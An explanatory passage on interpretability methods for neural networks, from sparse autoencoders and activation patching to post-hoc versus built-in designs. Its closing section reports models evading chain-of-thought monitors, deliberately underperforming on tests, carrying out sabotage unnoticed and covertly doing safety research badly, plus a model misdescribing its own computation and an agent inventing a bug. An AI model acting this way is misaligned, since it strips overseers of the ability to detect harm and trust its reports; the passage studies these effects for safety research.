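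The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises the total strength of the features. Engineers usually fix the length of each *d*ⱼ at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the second term by making the strengths tiny and the vectors huge.

Suppose a layer has two units, *c* is zero, and the list contains three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 of the first feature plus 1.6 of the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ. They also equal 2.0 of the third feature alone, with a penalty of 2.0λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature, which is how the method can separate features in superposition.

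An analyst still has to find out what each feature means, usually by reading the inputs that activate it most or by having a language model describe them. The features also depend on λ and the length of the list, both of which the analyst chooses. Unlike Steerling-8B, an ordinary model did not learn to use such features during its own training, so a feature that is easy to interpret might have no role in the model's computation.

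### Changing activations and tracing circuits

Researchers can test whether a network uses something by changing it and watching the output. There are three common interventions, which in this notation use a direction *v* of length 1:

- **Ablation** removes the direction: *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.
- **Steering** adds more of it: *h* becomes *h* + α*v*.
- **Patching** replaces an activation with the one that the network produced for a different input.

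Suppose the bank's network approves one applicant and refuses another who differs only in her postcode. An analyst reruns the network on the refused applicant, replacing one unit's activation with its value from the approved applicant. If the score now passes the threshold, that unit carries enough of the effect of postcode to change the decision. This is much better evidence than a probe provides. However, an intervention can create combinations of activations that no real input would produce, and other units may compensate for an ablated one.

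To find the circuit for a task in a trained model, researchers can test every connection by patching, but large models have too many. Attribution graphs use gradients instead. They estimate the effect of feature *i* on a later feature *j* as

*s*ᵢ × ∂*s*ⱼ/∂*s*ᵢ

and keep only the strongest connections between the input and the output. The result describes how the model handled one input, and researchers then test it with interventions. Whether only one circuit can fit a given network is a separate problem.

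In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, which did not match its actual computation.

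### Reading the words a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several of Anthropic's production models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words an activation makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text. It starts with the gradients of the final layer's activations with respect to those at an earlier layer ℓ and averages them over 1,000 prompts:

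*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

where *t* is a position in the text and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by *J*_ℓ, apply the model's usual output step and list the highest-scoring tokens. Averaging matters because the gradients for one prompt would also reflect how that particular prompt happens to use a concept.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the state's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the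 time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These results would mean less if the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8". To check, the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer.

Another experiment shows how much of what a probe finds may be irrelevant to an output. For 90 questions, the researchers built probes for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They then split each probe into a part made of at most 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically explained 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens components fixed, swapping the remainder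 worked in 6% of cases.

Information that the lens finds may not affect a particular output either. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set it several kinds of task. The language's name appeared in the readout at similar rates in all of them. For one Spanish passage, they replaced the "Spanish" direction with "French":

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
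|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The model continued in Spanish, so it must have used information about the language from outside the swapped directions. The "Spanish" that appeared in the readout therefore did not determine every later word.

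Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but in the most extensive version of this experiment, its accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero. The researchers conclude that these directions form something like a global workspace, a system proposed in neuroscience that makes a small selection of information available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

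*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) presents responses from researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, see numerous parallels but also important differences, such as the models' lack of the brain's sustained feedback loops. They also question the finding that about 25 directions are active at a time, since several words may describe one idea. They cite the addition study as evidence that a model has limited access to its own processing.

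The swaps are direct evidence that some J-lens directions affect some answers, even if the comparison with the brain turns out to be wrong. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own researchers, working on models whose weights are not public. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for the commentary.

The lens also has technical limits. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear clearly. A list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers could not interpret some readouts from later layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical analysis of the method, argues that most pairs of positions contribute only noise to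 the average. It proposes using only the pairs with the largest gradients, and separating what the lens shows about nearby words from what it shows about more persistent concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to examine an effect of training. They trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the test, the model had to summarise the work and was not asked to reflect. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team removed 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement, so some of the effect of training lay outside the selected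 directions.

The same gap matters when monitoring a model for harmful plans. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging suspicious transcripts because it takes little compute to run, but they do not claim it would catch every plan. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might bypass these directions, as the continuation of the Spanish passage did.

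## Why is most work on deep networks done after training?

Surveys often state that most interpretability research examines finished models. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classifies most techniques as post-hoc, and Gao and colleagues describe post-hoc analysis as the long-standing default for complex neural models. In a journal editorial, *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (2024), Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues write that the field began by focusing strongly on post-hoc methods for black-box models, meaning models whose workings people cannot follow. Few researchers have sorted papers by stage to check the claim, and those who did got different answers.

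### Counting papers by stage

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) uses almost the same three stages as the 2017 tutorial. It found post-hoc methods in 51 papers, methods built into the model in 23 and data methods in 20. The groups can overlap, since 23 papers combined several methods in one system. Neto and colleagues analysed 81 papers on biometrics and also found much less work on data or model design than on finished models. Both reviews cover narrow fields.

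The broadest count, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, had a different result. They used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about explainability papers from six editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. One question was whether a paper claims to be mainly about post-hoc explanations of black-box models, and another was whether it claims to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. They then did the same for CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language conference.

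| Conferences | Mainly post-hoc | Mainly interpretable by construction |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, 2023–25 | 25% | 50% |
| CVPR 2025 | 15% | 38% |
| ACL 2025 | 31% | 30% |

Only 16% of the papers from the machine-learning conferences, and none from CVPR or ACL, were mainly about models other than neural networks, so decision trees and other simple models can't account for the right-hand column.

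Many papers fit neither description. A study of a network's circuits, for example, examines a finished model but may not claim to explain a black box. If every paper not mainly about interpretable design counted as work after training, such work would make up about 50% of the papers at the machine-learning conferences, 62% at CVPR and 70% at ACL. These are upper limits if the language model classified the papers correctly.

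The answers may not all be correct. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of them, each for one question about one paper, against their own answers and agreed with 88%. There were 20 questions, so that is about one check per question. The percentages for these two questions also fit a larger pool than the 617 papers in the main analysis. For NeurIPS 2023, for instance, they fit 38 and 73 papers out of 151, while most other figures for that conference fit a total of 114. Some of the extra papers may not have been about explainability.

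The result also depends on what counts as built in. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) classified 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. Its built-in category includes attention mechanisms, which set how much weight a network gives to each part of its input. Transformers use attention throughout, so a paper that presents a transformer's attention weights as an explanation could count as built-in work. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a long-running dispute over whether such weights explain anything.

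The older surveys and the newer count could both be right if research has shifted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) reports that interest in designs with built-in interpretability is rising because of doubts about how robust and faithful post-hoc explanations are.

Post-hoc methods seem to be more dominant in practice than in published research. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Thirty-four had used post-hoc methods and 18 had used an inherently interpretable model; nine had used both. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to answer. Still, post-hoc methods probably dominate in practice and in some applied fields, and perhaps in research on language. The best available count doesn't show that they dominate recent research on deep networks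 as a whole.

### Models that already exist

One obvious reason to study a finished model is that explaining its output takes far less computation than training a new model, so anyone with a question about an existing model will try that first. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then another 150 billion. To explain one prompt of 1,000 tokens using integrated gradients with 300 gradient calculations, an analyst runs the equivalent of 300,000 tokens forward and backward through the model. Training processed about 4.5 million times as many.

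Cost matters much less to a company that is about to train a new model anyway, because the only added expense is that of the interpretable design, including any labelled data. Some post-hoc work also has to be repeated. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations of one model, so the next model usually needs a new one.

Many people who want to understand a model cannot change it. A bank, for example, may have bought its network from a supplier. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a domain expert who wants to impose safety constraints but has no authority to retrain the model.

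Lack of control over training doesn't fully explain why most of this work is done afterwards. Anthropic trains Claude itself, and its researchers still built attribution graphs and the J-lens to study finished versions of it. A company that controls training must have other reasons for waiting. Two likely reasons are that it doesn't know what to build into the model to make it interpretable, and that it expects doing so to reduce performance.

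### Why pixels and tokens are hard to constrain

Neto and colleagues note that rule-based, per-feature and linear models are limited by the meaning of the original inputs. The bank can require that a higher income never lower the score because income has a clear meaning. A similar rule for a single pixel would make no sense, since the pixel in row 80, column 112 may show a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next.

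Additive models also fail on pictures for a mathematical reason. Take a picture with two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and suppose that a model should report an edge when exactly one of them is bright. An additive model gives each pixel its own curve and reports an edge when *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) exceeds a threshold *t*. It would have to satisfy

*f*₁(1) + *f*₂(0) > *t* and *f*₁(0) + *f*₂(1) > *t*

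*f*₁(0) + *f*₂(0) ≤ *t* and *f*₁(1) + *f*₂(1) ≤ *t*

Adding the two conditions on the first line shows that the four values *f*₁(0), *f*₁(1), *f*₂(0) and *f*₂(1) sum to more than 2*t*, but adding the two on the second line shows that they sum to at most 2*t*, so no choice of curves can satisfy all four conditions. A GA²M could add a term for the pair, but a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs, and recognising a cat requires considering far more than two pixels at a time.

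Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, try to keep the readable curves by stacking them. The theorem behind them expresses a continuous function of *n* inputs as

*f*(*x*) = Σ_{q=1}^{2n+1} Φ_q( Σ_{p=1}^{n} φ_{q,p}(*x*_p) )

An analyst can plot every Φ and φ, because each is a curve of one variable. The formula has 820 inner curves and 41 outer ones for the bank's 20 inputs, and about five billion curves for the grey picture. A working KAN need not follow the formula's dimensions, but size is a problem in practice too. According to Gao and colleagues, Hou and colleagues found in 2025 that KANs often trained slowly and unstably, and did worse than standard networks, as the models or their inputs grew.

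Concept bottlenecks avoid the difficulty, but someone has to supply the concepts. Madsen and colleagues say that no suitable concept library existed at the scale of the text used to train language models, so they had to build Atlas.

Also, a designer can list only the concepts she thinks of. For addition, she would probably have listed carrying the 1, which appeared in Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its method but not in its computation. To find computations that nobody expected, researchers have to study a network that has already learned them. This is the best scientific reason for working after training, and better design doesn't remove it.

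### Are post-hoc tools easier to use?

Neto and colleagues say that post-hoc methods require less engineering effort. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of the 34 people who used post-hoc methods said they chose theirs because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research and testing.

These answers suggest why someone picks one post-hoc method over another. They are weaker evidence about why people choose post-hoc methods at all, because five of the nine respondents who used only interpretable models also gave ease as a reason. Six of the nine mentioned rigorous research, but nine people are too few to support much of a comparison.

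Many explanation methods aren't easy to apply. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* (Hasić and Krivić, 2026) reviewed 130 papers and examined 81 code repositories. About 95% of the code was research prototypes, and two thirds of the repositories were inconsistent with their papers. Convenience plausibly explains the use of LIME and SHAP, which have well-known software packages, but probably not the use of most methods in the literature.

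### Do understandable models predict less accurately?

Madsen and colleagues write that people often assume that making a model more interpretable makes it less capable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* gives a typical example, a chart that relates accuracy to interpretability for different families of models.

There is a simple mathematical argument behind the belief. Let *F* be all the models that the bank is willing to consider, *R* the readable ones among them, and *L* the error on the training records. Then

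min_{f∈R} *L*(*f*) ≥ min_{f∈F} *L*(*f*)

because the best model in a smaller set can't beat the best model in a larger set that contains it. But the two sides may be equal, and the inequality concerns training records only. On new cases the restricted model can win. Neto and colleagues point out that a constraint which reflects something true about the problem can lead to a better solution by excluding worse ones. This may be why the concept bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays.

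In the hospital studies, the GA²M did about as well as less readable models, or better. This is good evidence against a general trade-off between readability and performance for tabular data, meaning records with named columns such as income and age.

Results like these are the basis of an argument about the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best:

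{ *f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ min_{g∈F} *L*(*g*) + ε }

If the set is large and varied, it may well include a model that people can read. The hospital results are a small example, using AUC instead of error. Two of the five pneumonia models (the GA²M and the GAM) have an AUC within 0.005 of the best, as do three of the five readmission models (LogitBoost, the GA²M and the GAM). The GA²M and the GAM are readable, so a hospital that insisted on near-best accuracy could have chosen a readable model for both tasks.

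A large Rashomon set is likely when the records leave much of the outcome unexplained. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events, such as illness or losing a job, that her application cannot show, so different models reach roughly the same maximum accuracy. A clear photograph of a cat, by contrast, contains nearly everything needed to recognise it. A more flexible model has more accuracy to gain in such cases, so readable models are more likely to perform worse.

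Even for the bank, the argument gives a reason to expect a readable model but doesn't prove that one exists or provide a way to find it. A set can contain millions of nearly equivalent models that are all opaque.

Readable models have a weaker record on images and text. Neto and colleagues report that when face recognition adopted deep networks, the models became more opaque as they improved. In 2014 the best system missed 4.1% of the people it should have identified, and by 2018 the figure had fallen to 0.2%. But Neto and colleagues also credit larger databases and faster processors for the general success of such systems, so the improvement doesn't show how much accuracy came from giving up readability. To learn that, researchers would need to compare these systems with a readable one trained on the same faces.

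Closer comparisons suggest that building transparency into a model does reduce its performance, though by varying amounts. Concept bottlenecks lost a little accuracy on the bird photographs. Gao and colleagues write that models built to be transparent historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, though they think recent designs have narrowed the gap. Sparsity still makes weight-sparse transformers less capable, while the effect of Steerling-8B's concept layer on its performance is hard to isolate.

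The belief is often wrong for tabular data but has some support for images and text. A single chart ranking families of models can't show this, because the same family may do well on hospital records and badly on photographs.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The dispute over accuracy matters most when a model's decisions have serious consequences. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in the journal article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions. Moshkovitz and colleagues, citing Rudin among others, define interpretable models as those whose decision logic is explicit by design and simple enough for people to handle.

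Suppose the bank's network refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and the bank writes their letters using a decision tree that imitates the network. If the tree agrees with the network on 95% of these refusals, it would have approved the other 500 applicants, so any reason the bank takes from the tree for refusing them is wrong. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between an explanation and the model's computation a fidelity gap. A GA²M has no such gap because its terms produce the decision. If it is also as accurate as the network, the bank loses nothing by using it.

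The Rashomon argument matters because of that condition. For loan records and hospital risk scores, a readable model is often nearly as accurate as a black box, so a developer who prefers the black box should have to show what the extra accuracy is worth. Where the readable model is clearly less accurate, its extra mistakes can also harm people, and someone has to weigh them against decisions that nobody can properly explain.

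The survey gives a little support for using interpretable models in practice. All nine people who used only interpretable models said the models had helped at least moderately, compared with 76% of the 34 who used post-hoc methods. But people may choose interpretable models mainly for problems that suit such models, and they can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

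Rudin is also a co-author of the 2026 position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues. It prefers interpretable models "when feasible" but grants that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable design, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them. This is compatible with the 2019 recommendation, because a GA²M can replace a bank's loan-scoring network but not a general-purpose language model. If the bank starts using a language model to decide on loans, it can't defend the choice by pointing out that language models have no interpretable equivalent, because an interpretable model may still exist for its task.

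### What language models with built-in concepts change

Steerling-8B weakens the claim that nobody knows how to build an understandable language model. Its developers have published its concept library, architecture and training procedure, and the model is reasonably capable for its size. It also shows that designers can constrain a language model without attaching a rule to every token. Weight-sparse transformers also weaken the claim, by restricting connections, which requires no list of concepts.

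Neither has become a standard method. Steerling-8B is one company's model and far smaller than the leading ones, so a large developer adopting its design would risk untested behaviour at its own scale. The experiments with smaller models make it less likely that the performance loss grows with size, but they don't rule it out. Steerling-8B's residual is also a side channel, which lets information bypass the readable parts of the model. Gao and colleagues class designs with such channels as giving up some fidelity in exchange for capability.

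The new designs do not help people who need to understand an existing model, or who cannot retrain the one they use. Researchers also still have post-hoc work to do on models built with these designs, such as naming Steerling-8B's unlabelled concepts and finding out how its transformer activates the labelled ones.

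## Which methods do not fit the three stages?

Some methods do not fit the three stages because engineers do not always build a model once and then leave it alone. They may retrain a finished network to make it more readable, copy it into a simpler model, or study a network at intervals during training. Some of these cases fall into different categories under other classifications.

### Other ways to sort the methods

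Neto and colleagues call the same three stages pre-model, in-model and post-model. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* lists several alternatives to this division. It distinguishes pre-hoc from post-hoc methods, local from global explanations, and model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, from model-specific ones, which depend on how the model is constructed.

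*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) sorts methods by what people can learn from them. Transparency concerns how a model works, and people can look for it in the whole model, its parts or the algorithm that trained it. Post-hoc explanations, such as written justifications, pictures and similar cases, give people other information about the model, which can be useful even if it doesn't reveal how the model works.

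Applied to five familiar methods, these definitions give the following results:

| Method | Stage | Lipton's category | Pre-hoc or post-hoc | Local or global | Specific or agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts of the data | Pre-model | Neither | Pre-hoc | Neither | No model involved |
| GA²M | In-model | Transparency | Pre-hoc | Both | Specific |
| LIME | Post-model | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Local | Agnostic |
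| Integrated gradients | Post-model | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Local | Specific |
| Sparse autoencoder | Post-model | Unclear | Post-hoc | Both | Specific |

A GA²M is both global and local because its curves describe the whole model and its terms for one applicant explain her score. Sparse autoencoders are hard to place in Lipton's scheme. He counts visualising what a network has learned as post-hoc, but researchers use sparse autoencoders to find out how a network works, and he defines transparency as understanding how a model works.

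The most useful way to classify methods depends on who needs the explanation. A bank that can't see its network's weights needs a model-agnostic method, which works without them. A rejected applicant needs a local explanation of their own case and probably doesn't care at which stage it was produced.

Even within one classification scheme, different versions of a method can belong in different categories. In *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) list SHAP as model-specific because they discuss a version for ensembles of decision trees. Lundberg and Lee's general version needs only a model's outputs, so it is model-agnostic.

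### Post-hoc explanations built during training

Neto and colleagues point out that "post-hoc" and "post-model" mean different things. "Post-model" refers to timing. In Lipton's scheme, "post-hoc" describes how an explanation relates to the model, so an explanation can be post-hoc even if engineers built it during training.

One of Lipton's examples is a recommender system by McAuley and Leskovec. One part predicts users' ratings of products from hidden factors, and another finds topics in the written reviews. Both parts use the same factors, and training alternates between reducing the rating errors and improving the fit to the reviews. To explain why a product suits a user, the researchers show the top words from the matching topics. Under the three-stage scheme, this system would belong to the building stage, since the explanation depends on a constraint imposed during training. Lipton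 discusses it under post-hoc explanation because the words accompany the prediction without showing how the system calculated it.

Conversely, post-model interpretation can rely on what Lipton calls transparency. A clerk who opens the bank's additive model a year after training and reads its curve for debt is working post-model, but she is using the model's transparency because the curve is part of the calculation that sets applicants' scores.

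Mitros and Mac Namee use "post-hoc" even more loosely, for methods that engineers can integrate at different points in a model's life. They apply the term to an image classifier by Chen and colleagues that compares patches of a picture with learned prototypes, although they also call its classification process "interpretable by design". Anyone counting post-hoc papers to find out how much research examines finished models therefore has to check what each writer meant by the term.

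### Models converted by further training

Gao and colleagues call a method built-in, or intrinsic, regardless of timing, as long as the understandable parts lie on the computation path, so that changing them changes the output.

Suppose the bank's trained network describes an applicant with two activations, *h* = (0.5, 0.6), and calculates her score as 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ = 1.6. The bank approves scores above 1.5, so she gets the loan. Engineers then turn the network into a concept bottleneck. They keep the layers that produce *h*, use *h*₁ as the score for a concept called "steady earner", and train a new last step:

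score = 2.4 × steady earner

The same applicant now scores 1.2 and the bank refuses her. If a loan officer corrects "steady earner" from 0.5 to 0.7, her score rises to 1.68 and the bank approves her. The concept is on the path to the score, so the converted model is built-in by the criterion, even though the engineers started from a finished network. In the title *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, "post-hoc" means only that the conversion happens after the original network is trained.

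The concept explains the converted model's decisions, but it cannot explain why the original network approved the applicant, because 0.6 of her original score came from *h*₂, which the conversion removed. A bank that has to justify decisions the original network made last year still needs to examine that network.

Gao and colleagues also list B-cos language models as intrinsic, although engineers convert them from existing models. A converted network and one built in B-cos form from the start would get the same label if their weights were identical. This makes sense for people who have to use the model now. But the label doesn't show how much of the original computation survived the fine-tuning, so a researcher who wants to learn about the original model from the converted one has to compare the two.

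### Sparse layers fitted afterwards or trained in place

A sparse autoencoder is normally applied to a finished model, which keeps using its original activations. Gao and colleagues class it as post-hoc, partly because it reconstructs those activations only approximately.

An analyst could instead put the autoencoder on the path by feeding its reconstruction to the later layers. Take the activations *h* = (1.2, 1.6), which equal 2.0 times the feature (0.6, 0.8). The penalty on feature strengths makes the autoencoder understate them. With λ = 0.2, the strength *s* that minimises (2 − *s*)² + 0.2*s* is 1.9, and the reconstruction is (1.14, 1.52). If the network's last step is 0.5*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂, the results are:

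- with the original activations, 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, and the bank approves the loan;
- with the reconstruction, 0.57 + 0.912 = 1.482, and the bank refuses it.

The feature is now on the path, but the model is slightly different. The analyst can restore the original score by adding back the missing (0.06, 0.08), which contributes 0.078. She then has the original network's outputs and a feature she can edit to change them. Under a literal reading of the criterion, the network would now count as built-in, although nothing about its decisions has changed. As with Steerling-8B's residual, the sum would be exact even if no one could interpret the feature.

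Other designs train the sparse layer inside the model. With codebook features, the later layers receive only the selected codes, so the codes are clearly part of the computation that produces the output. CoCoMix, which Tack and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a sparse autoencoder in pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training. The model learns to predict concepts as well as the next token, and the predicted concepts are then mixed into its hidden states. The ordinary hidden states still carry information that does not go through the concepts, but Gao and colleagues count such hybrids as intrinsic despite their lower fidelity.

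This ruling is sensible, but it makes the boundary a matter of degree. Editing a concept changes the output whether the concept supplies 90% of the score and a side channel 10%, or the reverse. The criterion sets no minimum for the concept's share.

### Readable students of opaque teachers

Neto and colleagues describe distillation as a post-model approach that closely resembles in-model methods. The bank might train a small decision tree to imitate its network because, as they note, a simple model can be hard to train directly on a complex task. The tree's rules determine the tree's output but not the network's.

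The criterion works well here because applying it requires the bank to say which model makes its decisions. If the bank uses the network to make decisions and the tree to explain them, the explanation is post-hoc and may be wrong. If the bank replaces the network with the tree, the explanation is built in, even though the tree's rules are the same.

The tree's rules may still need explaining. Suppose one rule refuses everyone who applied at the riverside branch. An official can see that this rule caused a refusal, but the tree learned the rule by copying the network. To find out whether the pattern came from the repayment records or from a quirk of the network, she has to examine both.

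### Watching abilities form during training

Engineers usually save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training. By comparing these copies, called checkpoints, researchers can see when an ability or a habit appeared. Suppose an analyst has four checkpoints of the bank's network. She changes only the address on a set of test applications and measures how far the scores move on average:

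| Training step | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.31 |
| 4,000 | 0.33 |

Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the network began to rely heavily on addresses. The analyst can now look at the records it trained on in that interval, though the timing alone doesn't prove that those records caused the change.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a real example. Researchers from three universities and OpenAI tested whether language models could follow instructions about the reasoning they write before answering, such as solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". This ability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which software checks a model's answers and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones.

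Each checkpoint is a complete model, so researchers can examine it with post-hoc methods. But they want to explain the change from one checkpoint to the next, which isn't a property of the data, the design or the finished model. Among these schemes, Lipton's idea of transparency in the training algorithm comes closest. He was thinking of proofs that training will reach a unique solution. Researchers can prove this for linear models but not for deep networks, where checkpoints let them observe training instead.

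Gao and colleagues' criterion doesn't apply here, because a sequence of models has no single path from input to output. The stage also depends on how people use the result. If the bank is still training its network, the analyst can add better records and resume from step 2,000, which makes her study part of building the model. If training ended last year, the same four numbers only describe the network's history.

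### The reasoning that language models write

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without any special tool. The model produces it after training, but training determines whether the text is readable and how much it reveals. Reading it is therefore a post-model method that depends on developers keeping the text readable when they build the model.

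A language model takes each token it has written as input for the next, so the text lies on the path to the answer. For a prompt *x* and written reasoning *c*, the answer is

*y* = *f*(*x*, *c*)

The prompt also influences the answer directly, and the model can do part of the work in its hidden layers without writing it down. Written reasoning therefore has the same structure as a hybrid concept bottleneck, with the prompt acting as the side channel. If Gao and colleagues' view of hybrids also applies to written reasoning, the text is a built-in explanation with reduced fidelity. An account that a model gives after answering, however, cannot have influenced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 only after it had produced its answer.

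Text on the path may still not affect the answer in a given case. Suppose a language model writes "her debts are 60% of her income" and then recommends refusing a loan. An analyst changes 60% to 10% and lets the model continue from there. If it now recommends approval, the sentence affected its recommendation. If it still recommends refusal, the refusal may have another cause. The result can differ from one applicant to the next, so the analyst has to apply the criterion to each answer separately.

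Most of the recent evidence is about monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell important things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, because a text may leave out most of the computation and still show that the model plans to cheat. But if a model can misbehave without any sign of it in the text, then the text is not a faithful account of what produced the behaviour.

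In July 2025, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, published a position paper that called monitorable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety (TNW, 2026). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could catch misbehaviour far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Baker and colleagues, found that monitors did even better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitors the reasoning behind its replies.

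Early in 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, partly because models were bad at controlling it. In a study reported by The Decoder, most of the models followed instructions about their reasoning less than 10% of the time, but they did much better with instructions about their final answers. For example, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, identified the mistake and then used it four more times.

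OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from the model's system card, the document that describes its safety tests. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the models altered their text as instructed at these rates:

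| Model | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In some successful simulated attacks, Astra only issued commands to its tools and wrote no reasoning for anyone to read.

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But the decline seems to extend beyond deliberate evasion. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's finding that monitorability also decreased in the company's standard tests, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes its finding that monitorability was lower at most output lengths. OpenAI later investigated safety research tasks that Astra had quietly done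 badly. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company found no obvious decision to underperform in the reasoning from most sessions, and one of its researchers said there was no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. According to the next version's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that version is better than Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

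These are mostly OpenAI's measurements of its own models. The company had little to gain from publishing an unflattering result, so the decline is more believable, but outsiders can't easily tell how far it extends to other developers' models.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) examined possible causes using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, which improves with better text prediction and some changes of architecture. The second is how well a model controls what it writes, which reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase. The earlier study had found that reinforcement learning reduced this control, so the effect probably depends on the model and the kind of training. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect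 more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

A model's architecture can let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each token. The safety experts Fortune cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque. That design choice would remove the readable reasoning, which had served as an explanation without anyone having to design it.

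### Which parts of a network count as understandable?
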